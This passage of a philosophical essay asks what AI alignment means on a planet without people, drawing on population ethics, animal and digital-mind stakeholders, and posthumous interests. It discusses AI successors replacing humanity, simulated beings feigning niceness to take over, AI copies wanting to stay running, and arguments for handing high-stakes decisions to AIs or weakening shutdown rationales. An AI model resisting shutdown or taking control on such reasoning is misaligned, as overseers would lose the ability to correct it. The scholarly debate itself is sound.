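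One objection to defining "aligned" as "morally good" is that it changes the subject from alignment to goodness. Carlsmith's example of Fred, an AI that faithfully shares Bob's goal of making paperclips, shows why we might want two words. Fred is aligned with Bob but isn't good. If the two words meant the same thing, we could no longer describe Fred as an AI that is dangerous because it does exactly what its maker wanted.

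A supporter can reply that alignment is still a relation, but to the external normative standard that Jha and colleagues describe rather than to a person. Dale and Saad also suggest that the correct target may vary with context. A personal assistant that affects only its user might follow that user's preferences, but a system that can shape humanity's future shouldn't depend on one person's whims. The supporter's reply makes the definition legitimate, provided we say which standard we mean. The two kinds of alignment still aren't equivalent, because an AI could have either one without the other.

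Anti-realists object for a different reason. They think there are no independent moral truths for the AI to follow. Some think all moral claims are false. Others are constructivists, who think moral truths are whatever a certain procedure would produce from the attitudes of actual moral thinkers. Dale and Saad compare this with etiquette, which would have been different if our attitudes had been. In a universe without moral thinkers, the procedure would have no attitudes to start from, just as there would be no etiquette.

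Constructivists could answer that *our* attitudes settle what is right everywhere, including in worlds where we don't exist. We can disapprove of drowning a herd even in a world where nobody would disapprove of it. This gives the AI a standard, but it brings humans back into the definition as judges from another world. Bostrom considers two fallbacks if there are no suitable moral truths. The AI could do what humanity would want on reflection, or it could shut itself down. If humanity never existed, only shutting down still has a clear meaning.

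Even realists may doubt that an AI could discover the moral truth. Dale and Saad illustrate the problem with an example. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief might still be true by luck, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill. According to these arguments, it favored values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were true, so we aren't justified in trusting them.

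Our judgement about Moore's two worlds looks especially vulnerable to this argument. Disgust at filth plausibly evolved because it kept our ancestors away from disease, which would explain why we judge an unseen heap of filth to be worse than a mountain, whether or not it is. Telling the AI to find the truth for itself may not help. Dale and Saad note that choosing "the true moral theory" as a target is itself a normative judgement, so the most ambitious debunking arguments apply to it too. An AI that learned its moral ideas from human writing could also inherit our errors.

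One reply is that many debunking arguments are local, meaning that they target only some values. Dale and Saad cite Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that evolution undermines egoism but not impartial concern for everyone's welfare. If they are right, we could lose confidence in Moore's verdict and still have good reason to object when an AI drowns a herd. Another reply is that debunking arguments threaten our knowledge of moral truths, not the truths themselves. This preserves the definition but gives little help to an engineer who has to build the AI.

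An AI that is uncertain which moral theory is true might still have some guidance. Suppose it has no welfare of its own and is alone on an empty planet that nobody will ever visit. It can leave a mountain range standing or grind it into gravel for no purpose. It gives a probability of 0.9 to welfarism and 0.1 to the view that natural beauty has value of its own. Welfarism ranks the two options equally, so even a small probability that beauty matters favours leaving the mountains alone. The AI doesn't need to compare amounts of value across the two theories, a comparison that Dale and Saad identify as a difficulty for weighing moral theories against each other.

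Debunking arguments could remove this guidance. If our preference for mountains over gravel is an accident of evolution, then any impersonal value might just as well favour gravel. Suppose the AI splits the 0.1 evenly between a theory that favours mountains and one that favours gravel by the same amount. The two theories cancel out, and the AI again has no reason to choose one landscape over the other.

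## How population ethics ranks the world with nobody in it

Welfarism counts any two empty worlds as equally good, but an AI may also have to compare an empty world with a populated one. Suppose an AI with no welfare of its own is in a universe where nobody has ever lived. It can create people and predict how their lives will go. Its options are to create nobody, 100 people with decent lives, or one person with a miserable life. Population ethics, the branch of ethics that compares worlds with different populations, has several theories about which option is best.

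The theories measure welfare over a whole life. *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2001) follows the usual convention of giving welfare 0 to a neutral life, one as good as a life without any experiences. Lives above 0 are worth living and lives below 0 are not. Let each of the 100 people have welfare 5 and the miserable person −10.

### Three formulas

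Take a population $X$ of $n$ people with welfare levels $u_1,\dots,u_n$. *Total utilitarianism* adds up the levels, *average utilitarianism* divides that sum by $n$, and *critical-level utilitarianism* subtracts a fixed amount $c$ from each level before adding:

$$V_T(X)=\sum_{i=1}^n u_i\qquad V_A(X)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u_i\qquad V_C(X)=\sum_{i=1}^n (u_i-c)$$

The critical level $c$ is the welfare at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. Total utilitarianism is the special case where $c=0$.

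For an empty world, as before, the sums are 0 and the average is 0/0, so it is undefined. With a critical level of 6, the AI's options have these values:

| Theory | Create nobody | Create 100 people at 5 | Create one person at −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0 | 500 | −10 |
| Critical level 6 | 0 | −100 | −16 |
| Average | undefined | 5 | −10 |

Total utilitarianism favours creating the 100 people, and the critical-level theory favours creating nobody. Both rank the empty world above some populated ones, whereas a formal theory of agents discussed later has to rank the empty universe worst. Average utilitarianism prefers the 100 people to the miserable person but gives no verdict on whether to create anyone. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) leaves empty worlds out of its formal framework because average utilitarianism and some other theories do not evaluate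 them. That is harmless in a paper about very large populations, but the AI can't leave out the empty world, because keeping the world empty is one of its options.

Subtracting a critical level of 6 from everyone's welfare avoids what Derek Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*, that for any population with excellent lives, a much larger one with lives barely worth living would be better. In *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, Sakamoto (2024) compares 101 people who barely survive in poverty, at welfare 1, with ten people who have a decent quality of life, at welfare 10. Total utilitarianism ranks the poor population higher, because its total welfare is 101 and the other's is 100. With a critical level of 6, the ranking reverses, because the poor population is worth −505 and the other is worth 40.

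In the table, however, the subtraction makes creating one miserable person better than creating 100 people whose lives are worth living. Philosophers call such a verdict the *sadistic conclusion*. Blackorby and colleagues defend critical-level theories even though one with a critical level of 30 ranks a single person at −30 above four people at 10. They think that avoiding such verdicts would mean giving up a more important principle, which lets us ignore people whom a decision doesn't affect. In our example, the AI could avoid acting on the sadistic verdict by creating nobody, which is better than either alternative, but the verdict would matter if the AI had to create someone.

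### Choosing a value for the empty world

Average utilitarianism doesn't assign a value to the empty world, so we can choose any number. Let $V_A(\varnothing)=v$. The choice of $v$ doesn't affect comparisons between populated worlds, but it does affect what the AI should do. If $v=0$, it should create the 100 people. If $v=7$, it should create nobody. If $v=-20$, even creating the miserable person is better than leaving the world empty. Someone who accepts average utilitarianism for every populated world could consistently accept any of these values.

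The zeros in the table are less secure than they look, too. Blackorby and colleagues describe a wider family of theories in which the critical level can depend on how many people there already are. If $c_k$ is the critical level for a population of $k$, the value of a world is

$$(u_1-c_0)+(u_2-c_1)+\dots+(u_n-c_{n-1})$$

An empty world is still worth 0, so $c_0$ is the welfare at which a world with one person is as good as a world with nobody. The value of every populated world includes the term $-c_0$ once, so raising $c_0$ by 10 lowers all these values by 10 and doesn't change their order. Blackorby and colleagues therefore note that $c_0$ is arbitrary unless we rank the "null alternative", in which no one ever lives. A total utilitarian who had only thought about populated worlds could set $c_0=600$. Creating the 100 people would then be worth $500-600=-100$, so it would be better to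 create nobody.

To settle $c_0$, we need principles for comparing the empty world with populated ones. *Population Ethics and the Value of Life* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2005) discusses two that would do this if extended to the empty world. Both concern adding a person when nobody else is affected. Under the *negative expansion principle*, adding a person with negative welfare makes the world worse, so $c_0$ can't be negative. Under *Pareto plus*, adding a person with positive welfare makes the world better, so $c_0$ can't be positive. Anyone who accepts both must set $c_0=0$, as total utilitarians usually do.

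Blackorby and colleagues reject Pareto plus and propose the negative expansion principle instead. They think Pareto plus relies on the idea that people who don't exist have interests, and they prove that it leads to the repugnant conclusion, given some modest assumptions about equality and impartiality.

Their proof adds people to a world that already has some, so we could accept Pareto plus only for the empty world. Suppose we set $c_0=0$ and use a critical level of 6 for everyone after the first person. Creating one person at welfare 5 is then worth 5, but creating all 100 is worth $5-99=-94$, so the AI should create exactly one. It is hard to see why the first person should be treated so differently, and Blackorby and colleagues object to theories with varying critical levels because such theories give moral significance to particular numbers of people.

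*Existence independence* avoids this problem. Under this axiom, the ranking of two worlds doesn't depend on whether they also contain people who are equally well off in both. To support it, Blackorby and colleagues imagine a group that leaves Earth on a spaceship, founds a colony near a distant star and loses contact. The colonists and the people on Earth can no longer affect each other. It seems the colonists should be able to choose between their options without finding out how many people live on Earth or how happy they are. An AI on a remote planet could be in the same position.

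The formal version of the axiom covers only populated worlds, but we can extend it. Imagine a bystander at welfare 3 whom the AI can't affect. If the bystander makes no difference to the ranking, creating the 100 people is better than leaving the world empty exactly when adding them to the bystander's world is better than not adding them. Under total utilitarianism, adding them is already better because it raises the total from 3 to 503. The theory must therefore rank the 100 people above the empty world, which rules out $c_0=600$. The same reasoning applied to other populations shows that $c_0$ must equal every later critical level. Blackorby and colleagues report that, given their basic axioms, existence independence allows only theories with a single critical level, including versions that give extra weight to the worst off.

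Average utilitarianism fails this test whatever the value of $v$. Adding 100 people at welfare 5 to a world with one bystander at 3 raises the average to about 4.98, but adding them to a world with one bystander at 8 lowers it to about 5.03. No answer for the empty world matches both.

Someone could accept independence for populated worlds but reject it for the empty world. They might think it matters a great deal that the universe contains at least one conscious being, so that the first person adds something the second doesn't. The spaceship example gives them no reason to change their mind, because both of the worlds it compares contain people.

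### Worlds that only look empty

A planet whose people have died out does not count as an empty world here, because its past matters too. In *Should We Value Population?* (2005), John Broome calls everyone who ever lives the timeless population. An AI on such a planet can apply average utilitarianism, but it has to include the dead in the average.

Suppose a million people lived on the planet before they died out, with an average welfare of 8. Creating the 100 people at welfare 5 lowers the average by about 0.0003, while creating the miserable person lowers it by about 0.00002. Average utilitarianism therefore ranks creating the miserable person above creating the 100, the reverse of its ranking in an empty universe. If the dead had an average welfare of 3 instead, creating the 100 would rank highest of the three options.

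Critical-level utilitarianism gives the same verdicts if the critical level is the average welfare of the dead. With $c=8$, the 100 people are worth −300 and the miserable person −18. Tarsney and Thomas prove that when the population a choice doesn't affect is large enough, average utilitarianism agrees with a critical-level theory whose critical level is that population's average welfare.

Tarsney and Thomas also argue that the actual background population is enormous if we include animals and past lives. In the 2020 version of the paper, they estimate that quintillions of insects and other animals are alive at any one time. So if an AI from Earth reaches a lifeless planet, it can use average utilitarianism to decide whether to create people. But the answer depends on how well other lives have gone, including insect lives, and the AI may have no way to find out. It wouldn't need this information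 if it used a critical-level theory with a fixed $c$.

### Reasons to create people

In all of these theories, a very good life can count in favour of creating someone, and a very bad life can count against it. Many people instead hold the *procreation asymmetry*, which Teruji Thomas describes in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* as the view that we ought to avoid creating additional bad lives, but that nothing requires us to create additional good ones. On this view, the AI must not create the miserable person, but it may either create the 100 people or leave the world empty.

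Broome begins from a similar intuition in a remark by Jan Narveson: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome takes "neutral" to mean neither good nor bad, and shows that it can't mean "equally good" for a whole range of lives. His argument also applies to an empty world. Suppose an empty world is exactly as good as a world with one person at welfare 3, and exactly as good as a world with the same person at welfare 5. The two one-person worlds would then be equally good, but the second is better because the person is better off in it. So there is at most one level of welfare at which creating a person is exactly as good as creating nobody. As Bykvist (2007) explains, Broome puts this level above that of a life that is neutral for the person living it.

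Broome suggests that the intuition might survive as a claim about duty. A couple could make the world better by having a child, yet do nothing wrong by not having one. Similarly, the AI could agree with total utilitarians that the 100 people would make the world better and still be free to leave the world empty. The AI has to create them if alignment means always doing what is best, but not if it means never violating a duty.

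Another way to support the asymmetry starts from people's interests. Arrhenius (2015), in *The Affirmative Answer to the Existential Question and the Person Affecting Restriction*, states the *person-affecting restriction*, which says that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. If the AI leaves the world empty, nobody misses out on a good life, so it seems that no one has a complaint. But nobody benefits from avoiding a miserable life either. If an empty world can't be better for a miserable person than a world in which she exists, the restriction implies that creating her doesn't make the world worse. The restriction then supports the asymmetry's claim about good lives but undermines its claim about miserable ones.

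### Whether existence can be better for someone

So it matters whether existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. Parfit and Broome worried that it can't. Suppose Eve has a good life, and existing is better for her than never existing. It seems to follow that never existing would have been worse for her. But if Eve had never existed, nothing would have been better or worse for her.

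*Better to be than not to be?* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2012) replies that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. "Better for" relates two outcomes to a person, so the relation can hold only if that person exists. Since Eve exists, her existence can be better for her than her non-existence. If she had never existed, nothing could have been worse for her. The reply relies on a fitting-attitude theory of value, in which one outcome is better for Eve than another if it is fitting to prefer it for her sake.

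Bykvist, in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*, takes a position in between. We can benefit Eve by creating her, in the sense that her life contains things good for her. But she isn't better off than she would otherwise have been, because nothing has value for a person who doesn't exist, "not even neutral value". On this view, Eve has no welfare level in the empty world, not even 0, even if the empty world as a whole has value 0. Total utilitarians can accept this, since they compare the value of worlds and don't need to claim that creating Eve makes her better off.

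If Arrhenius and Rabinowicz are right, someone who accepts the person-affecting restriction can condemn creating the miserable person, because once she exists, existing is worse for her than never existing. But once the 100 people are created, existing is better for each of them, so the restriction no longer prevents us from calling their creation an improvement. Anyone defending the asymmetry has to find some further difference between the two cases.

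Melinda Roberts offers an account of the asymmetry in *Modal Ethics* (2018). She thinks merely possible people have moral status, but that a loss of welfare matters morally only if the person exists in the world where they have less. She also assigns people a welfare of 0 in worlds where they don't exist. The miserable person exists at −10 when she could have had 0, so her loss counts. If the AI leaves the world empty, the 100 people each have 0 instead of 5, but their losses don't count because they don't exist in that world. If the AI creates them at 5 when it could have given them 7, their losses do count. This produces the asymmetry exactly, but someone who agrees with Bykvist would reject assigning a welfare of 0 to people who don't exist.

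The philosopher Johann Frick avoids these zeros by treating our reasons to make people's lives go well as conditional on those people existing. Similarly, making a promise gives you a reason to keep it, but you have no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. In an empty world, no such reason goes unmet, so the AI has no reason of this kind to create people. But if it creates the miserable person, it has a reason to give her a good life and is certain to fail.

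Like some definitions of alignment, "Make sure that everyone's life goes well" is trivially satisfied if nobody exists. But it can still rule out some policies, since the AI can create someone and then fail to make sure their life goes well.

The asymmetry is harder to apply when the AI is unsure how lives will go. Suppose each of the 100 people has a 1 per cent chance of ending up at −10 instead of 5. On average, 99 of them will have good lives and one will be miserable, for an expected total of 485. But if good lives don't count in favour of creating people, only the expected −10 is left, and the AI should create nobody. The same reasoning would prevent it from creating almost anyone, since few lives are guaranteed to be good. Thomas treats finding a plausible way to handle uncertainty as a central problem for the asymmetry.

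On David Benatar's view, an empty world is better than any world where people suffer even a little. He thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives someone. An empty world therefore has an advantage and no disadvantage. Critics can ask why absent pleasure has to deprive someone to be bad if absent pain can be good without benefiting anyone.

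### Lives that are neither better nor worse than nothing

Defenders of neutrality can also argue that creating a decent life is incomparable with creating nobody, meaning that it is not better, worse or exactly as good. This avoids Broome's argument about welfare 3 and 5, because two worlds can each be incomparable with a third even though one is better than the other.

Suppose that adding a person with welfare between 0 and 8 makes a world incomparable with the original. *The structure of critical sets*, by Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, shows that, under plausible conditions, the welfare levels with this effect must form an unbroken interval. In one version of the theory, a world is better than another only if it has a higher value at every critical level in the interval. The 100 people at welfare 5 have a value of 500 at a critical level of 0 and −300 at a critical level of 8, so creating them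 is incomparable with creating nobody. The miserable person has a value between −18 and −10, so creating her alone still makes the world worse.

If the AI instead creates all 101 people, their value is 490 with a critical level of 0 and −318 with a critical level of 8, so this world is incomparable with the empty one. By creating 100 supposedly neutral lives alongside a miserable one, the AI has avoided making the world worse. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it swallows up good and bad things that we would expect to count. He thinks it makes the theory useless in practice. For example, global warming will kill many people, but it will also change the size of future populations, so we might have to conclude that it isn't bad overall.

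*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) presents a more recent argument against incomparability. It starts with lives that seem incomparable, such as an artist's and a banker's, and extends the argument to populations of different sizes. We can build a similar case in which one outcome is the empty world. Suppose the AI can create Cleo, Dan, both or neither, and has two plans that depend on a coin toss.

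| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only Cleo exists, at 5 | Only Dan exists, at 5 |
| B | Cleo and Dan both exist, at 5.1 | Nobody exists |

Cleo and Dan each have a 50 per cent chance of existing under either plan, but each would have a slightly better life under plan B. Tarsney and colleagues defend a principle, *Personal Good*, which implies that plan B is better. But if lives between 0 and 8 make worlds incomparable, neither outcome of plan B is better than either outcome of plan A. A second principle, *Negative Dominance*, holds that one gamble can't be better than another if none of its possible outcomes is better than any of the other's, which implies that plan B isn't better. We therefore have to give up one of the two principles or the claim that lives between 0 and 8 make worlds incomparable.

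Personal Good is hard for someone with person-affecting sympathies to reject, because it compares only gambles that give each person the same chance of existing and so doesn't assume that existing is better than not existing. Tarsney and colleagues think a defender of incomparability would most naturally reject Negative Dominance instead, and the interval theory shows how. Plan B has a higher expected value than plan A at every critical level from 0 (5.1 to 5) to 8 (−2.9 to −3), so someone who thinks it is indeterminate which level is correct can prefer plan B. The argument is more of a problem for people who think the outcomes are incomparable as a basic fact, with no complete rankings behind them.

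Tarsney and colleagues attribute a more extreme view to Ralf Bader, in which adding a person to a world always makes the new world incomparable with the original, however good or bad the person's life is. On that view, the world containing only the miserable person isn't worse than the empty one. An AI that relied on this ranking alone would have no reason to avoid creating her.

### An AI that could populate its world

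Once an AI in an empty universe can create people, its choices matter even to a welfarist. Most of the theories above agree that it shouldn't create the miserable person, but they disagree about the 100 people. Someone has to choose between the theories to settle this, because the theories would still disagree given better information about the planet or more accurate predictions of the people's lives.

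An AI with limited supplies would also have to decide how many people to create. *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1997) studies this choice for a planner who divides a fixed amount of one resource equally among everyone alive. Average utilitarianism recommends a population of one, however much of the resource there is, because sharing it with a second person would lower the average. Blackorby and colleagues note that we can amend the theory to allow a population of zero when the resource is very scarce. In effect, this means choosing a value $v$ for the empty world and creating nobody if even a single person's wellbeing would be below $v$.

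Blackorby and colleagues also show that a consistent AI could either fill the planet with people or leave it empty. Suppose the AI is willing to leave the world empty when it has 100 tonnes of food. It must also be willing to leave it empty when it has only 50 tonnes, because it could do anything with 100 tonnes that it could do with 50. They prove that any rule fits some consistent ranking if it meets this condition and uses up the whole resource whenever it creates people.

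Creating people would also give the AI possible principals. The 100 people could tell it what to do, and definitions of alignment based on human wishes would start to apply. But those wishes can't guide the AI's decision to create the people, because the wishes won't exist unless it creates them. If the AI could also choose what people would want, it might create 100 who wanted the ice to melt. Melting it would then count as doing what its principals wanted.

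## Animals, digital minds and the dead as stakeholders

A world without people may already contain beings that count as stakeholders, even if the AI never creates any people. The planet in our example has grazing herds. The AI may itself have interests, and so may other minds that run on its machines. If people once lived there, they may have left wishes that the AI can still honour or ignore. Neither the herds nor the dead can give the AI new instructions, so a definition of alignment that requires only stakeholders is easier to apply here than one that requires a principal.

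### Animals

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, which gives an AI the goal of doing what humans would agree they want if they knew more and had longer to think. Animals can benefit from this only if humans would care about them on reflection. Supporters can argue that if animals deserve consideration, reflective humans would want the AI to give it to them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that human preferences already include the well-being of animals, and that an AI that cared about animals directly would care about them more than humans do.

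Neither argument covers animals on a planet where people have never lived. If animals matter only because humans care about them, they have no protection in a world without humans.

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret objects to the indirect route even in a world full of people. Suppose a laboratory extrapolated only the wishes of men, or only those of its chief executive. On reflection they might want the AI to treat everyone equally, but we would still reject the plan because they might not. Moret thinks that leaving out animals is riskier still. People tend to care most about those close and similar to them, and factory farming shows how little weight they have given other species.

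Moret's alternative is *sentientist coherent extrapolated volition*. Its goal is to fulfil what all sentient beings that the AI can affect would agree they want if they had much longer to think and better circumstances for doing so. A being is included if there is a non-negligible chance that it is sentient. Humans are included only because they are sentient, so animals would still be included in a world without people.

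The AI then needs a substitute for instructions. In Moret's proposal, it builds a detailed model of each animal's mind, gives the simulated mind more knowledge and better reasoning, and identifies the resulting preferences, all without changing the animal itself. Moret points out that humans can't work out their own extrapolated preferences unaided either, and argues that a method that works on human minds should also work on simpler ones. He admits that we have no idea what a squirrel would want if it knew more and reasoned better.

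Conitzer's invented memoirs describe humans serving ants. In them, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, because time would pass more slowly for them and they could watch other colonies develop quickly. Engineers then build the spaceships. But an ant that understood relativity would be very different from a real ant, so Conitzer doubts that the question of what ants would want has a meaningful answer. He suggests that the council might end up simply maximising the ants' pleasure minus their pain, which would reflect the council's views about what is good for ants more than anything the ants want.

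That fallback may be a better place to start for grazing animals. An AI can observe their injuries, hunger and disease, and what they approach and avoid. A deer can't tell the AI to stop melting the ice, but it runs from rising water, and we can interpret that even if the deer can't reflect on what it wants. Someone still has to choose the measure of welfare. Suppose the AI can sterilise part of the herd, so fewer animals are born and fewer starve each winter. Whether this is an improvement depends on which theory of population ethics we accept, as with creating people.

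The AI must also decide how much weight to give each animal it includes when combining their interests. Suppose the planet has 200 deer, which are certainly sentient, and ten million insects, each with a 1 per cent chance of being sentient. If the AI weights each animal by its chance of being sentient, the deer have a combined weight of 200 and the insects 100,000. If it also assumes that a sentient insect has a ten-thousandth of a deer's capacity for welfare, the insects' combined weight falls to 10, even though every insect is still included.

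Yudkowsky has also worried that including animals could have results we wouldn't like, because their wishes are so unlike ours. On a planet without people, there would be nobody to dislike the results, but the animals' wishes could still conflict. Wolves need to eat deer, and deer would presumably object even if they could reflect on it carefully. An AI might conclude that it should remove every wolf, after which the growing herd would strip the pasture and starve. *Safe AI and moral AI* treats safety and moral alignment as separate goals, and gives priority to avoiding large-scale harm when they conflict. That would be a reason for the AI to leave the wolves alone until it understands how removing them would affect the pasture.

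### Stakeholders who don't exist yet

An AI that can create minds may be able to choose its own stakeholders. Moret considers a rule under which the AI must satisfy the wishes of whoever will exist after it acts. Under this rule, it could create vast numbers of digital minds with very simple wishes, satisfy those wishes, and ignore everyone else. Moret therefore proposes that the AI should act on the wishes of the beings that exist when it makes each decision, including any new beings once they exist.

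Let $B_t$ be the set of sentient beings at time $t$, and let $F(a,B)$ measure how well action $a$ is expected to fulfil the extrapolated wishes of the beings in $B$. The two rules are

$$\text{rejected: }\max_a F(a,B_{t+1}(a))\qquad\text{proposed: }\max_a F(a,B_t)$$

The AI's action affects who is in $B_{t+1}$, so under the rejected rule it can improve its score by changing the group. Moret's rule prevents this because $B_t$ is already fixed. Moret adds that the extrapolated beings in $B_t$ would understand how the rule works, so they would not let many new minds outvote them.

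This safeguard works only if someone already exists. On an empty planet with an AI that isn't sentient, $B_t=\varnothing$, so no action fulfils anyone's wishes better than any other. The AI is again free to create beings that want the ice to melt. It may also create minds that suffer. Moret's rule would require the AI to help them as soon as they existed, and he argues that this makes astronomical suffering very unlikely. But the rule gives the AI no reason not to create them. To forbid that on an empty planet, we need to add a principle such as the procreation asymmetry's rule against creating bad lives.

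An AI that looks after a herd is more like a guardian than an employee. It can fail in some of the ways an employee can, because its aims may differ from the herd's interests or it may not know what is good for the herd. But nobody delegated the job to it or gave it instructions, so it can't fail by misreading them. Calling this alignment limits the word to care of a stakeholder, which is only part of its usual meaning.

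### Digital minds

Digital minds could give instructions, so they could be principals as well as stakeholders. They might also be all that is left if AIs replaced humanity. Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* considers whether that could be a good outcome. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a commentary drafted with help from GPT-4, sets out his argument. Christiano separates whether an AI is a *moral patient*, meaning that we can harm or benefit it in ways that matter morally, from whether it would be good if the AI got what it wanted. An AI that suffers whenever it sees unused steel might deserve our sympathy, but that wouldn't be a good reason to let it turn the planet into paperclips.

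Many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano thinks this feeling comes from comparing AIs to children, and that comparing them to companies would be just as accurate. He gives the example of an "automated PepsiCo" that might spread through the universe, maximising profit or pursuing some strange descendant of that goal.

Christiano then describes an unaligned AI that might be a good successor. Suppose we simulate the evolution of life until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. If we find that its members are "nice", we give them control of our world. One test of niceness is whether they would do the same for a civilisation they had simulated. Christiano thinks we could also have a selfish reason to adopt this policy, because we might be living in such a simulation ourselves, and the people running it might be deciding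 whether to let us out.

The commentary raises several difficulties. "Nice" is hard to define even among humans. The simulated people might pretend to be nice in order to take over. They would also probably suffer, since evolution gave so many animals a capacity for pain. Even if the plan worked, Christiano would prefer an aligned AI, because it would give humanity more time to think before doing anything irreversible. Handing over to a good successor is a plausible fallback if alignment proves too difficult.

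Under Christiano's terminology, we can call a world without people good without calling it aligned. If the simulated civilisation inherits a universe that humans have left, the result may be very good, but Christiano still calls the successor unaligned because nobody designed it to do what humans want.

### Whether an AI's interests count

Barnett is more sympathetic to unaligned AIs in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. His argument starts from total utilitarianism, which counts a satisfied preference or a pleasant experience equally whoever has it. Suppose one planet has a million conscious AIs with human tastes, and another has a million conscious AIs that love paperclips. If every AI has a welfare of 5, the total welfare on each planet is 5 million. On this view, making AIs want what humans want doesn't by itself make the future better.

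It would if aligned AIs were more likely to be conscious, but Barnett doubts that they are. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a very simple flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved more than once, it may also arise in sophisticated AIs without anyone intending it. He adds that a person's desire for a luxury watch seems no nobler than an AI's desire for a paperclip, yet we think getting the watch can be good for the person.

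Octopuses are weaker evidence about AI than about other animals. Octopuses and humans both evolved nervous systems under pressure to find food and stay alive, while an AI might learn to run a mine in a very different way. Barnett replies that AIs trained to act in complex physical environments would face similar pressures. He also notes that on some utilitarian views, preferences matter even without consciousness. Whether a planet with only an AI on it has any stakeholders can therefore depend on which form of utilitarianism we accept.

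Aligned AIs might instead do more to fill the universe with happy beings, because some humans want that. Barnett thinks this effect is weak, because few people are total utilitarians and people mostly breed animals in large numbers to eat them. He concludes that alignment work could be good, bad or roughly neutral from a total utilitarian perspective. He does think alignment is valuable for the people alive today, whom a hostile AI might kill, but this main reason for preferring an aligned AI doesn't apply in a world without people.

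Counting AIs' interests also makes it harder to decide how to build them. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if we create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely difficult to avoid both endangering humanity and mistreating the AIs. A world without people changes this trade-off. Suppose designers build an AI to shut itself down whenever it meets a situation they didn't foresee. Among people, the extra safety might justify shutting down an AI that would otherwise have had a good future. On a planet where no people live or will ever arrive, the shutdown protects no humans, so only protecting animals or other beings could justify it.

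Current positions differ over how much authority should come with moral status. Under the constitution that Askell and Carlsmith wrote for Anthropic's models, Claude could be a stakeholder without being its own principal. A guest post that Forethought published in June 2026 argues for giving most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect carefully on morality, partly because those decisions affect many nonhuman sentient beings. The post argues that if there are objective values, we should follow them even where they conflict with what we want, and that otherwise reflective AIs will produce an improved version of human values.

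People may reject the first half of that argument when they see what it could require. Conitzer asks whether we would accept a superintelligent AI's verdict if the right thing to do turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a particular kind of lizard. The second half depends on AIs having human values to improve. If humans never existed and there are no objective values, an AI could still reflect on its own values, but there would be no particular reason to expect the result to resemble human values.

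### An AI alone

Suppose the AI has interests and shares the planet with no people, animals or other digital minds. If an aligned AI is one that does what its stakeholders want, this AI is aligned whenever it does what it wants. It can still make mistakes, such as driving a digger into a ravine, but it can't have the wrong goal. It would be equally aligned whether it levelled the mountains or left them alone, as long as it did what it wanted at the time.

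We avoid this result if alignment depends on the AI's welfare instead of its wishes. Suppose the AI suffers when its batteries run low, but wants ore so badly that it drains them every night and has a miserable life. Under this definition, it would be misaligned with itself, though we would call the same behavior imprudent in a person.

The AI can also harm its future self. Suppose it plans to rewrite its code next year so that it will be in constant pain for a century, because pain will make it dig faster. It wants this now, but later it will wish it had chosen differently. A traditional objection to duties to oneself is that you could release yourself from them whenever you liked, so they wouldn't bind you. But the later AI doesn't exist yet, so it can't release the present one. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit suggested that we ought not to do to our future selves what it would be wrong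 to do to other people. His suggestion is especially plausible here if the rewrite also replaces the AI's memories and goals, since the later AI would then have little in common with the one that made the choice.

The case is clearer with copies. Suppose the AI makes a thousand conscious copies of itself, works them for a day and deletes them. Once they exist, the original AI is no longer the only stakeholder, and the copies may not want to be deleted. Copies with identical programs can also conflict with each other if their goal is agent-relative, in the sense we used for reasons. If each copy's goal is "keep me running" and only one charged battery is left, each wants it for its own machine. If their goal is instead to dig as much ore as possible, whichever machine does the digging, they can agree on which one should get the battery.

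An AI that could edit its own wishes could easily satisfy them by wanting whatever is going to happen anyway. Moret's rule would require it to consult its present wishes before making that change, so an AI that cares about digging would have a reason to refuse. The rule keeps the AI faithful to its current goals but doesn't establish whether those goals were good to begin with.

### People who have died out

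Suppose the planet once had people, who buried their dead in the polar ice and asked the AI never to melt it. The last person died a century ago. The AI could now use the water to cool its machines, and nobody alive would mind.

Epicurus argued that death can't harm us, because while we exist we aren't dead, and once we are dead we no longer exist. His argument seems to apply even more strongly to events after death. If the AI melts the ice, there is nobody left for it to harm, and it is hard to say when any harm happens.

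In 1984 the philosopher George Pitcher defended *posthumous interests* by arguing that the victim of a harm after death is the person who was once alive. Suppose Mira was the last person born on the planet. Throughout her life it was true that nobody would be born after her, although only later events made it true. In the same way, if the AI melts the ice, the melting makes it true that Mira's hopes for her family's graves were always going to fail. Since the melting doesn't change how she felt, it affects how well her life went only if a life can go worse because of something the person never finds out about.

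Parfit gives an example that makes this hard to accept in general. You meet a stranger with a fatal disease and strongly want her to recover. Years later, when you have forgotten her, she does. It seems odd that her recovery would make your life go better. A defender of posthumous interests can reply that only some wishes affect how well our lives go, such as those about our own projects and families. Mira's wish about the graves would then count, but your wish for the stranger wouldn't. Anyone who thinks only experiences matter will deny that either wish counts.

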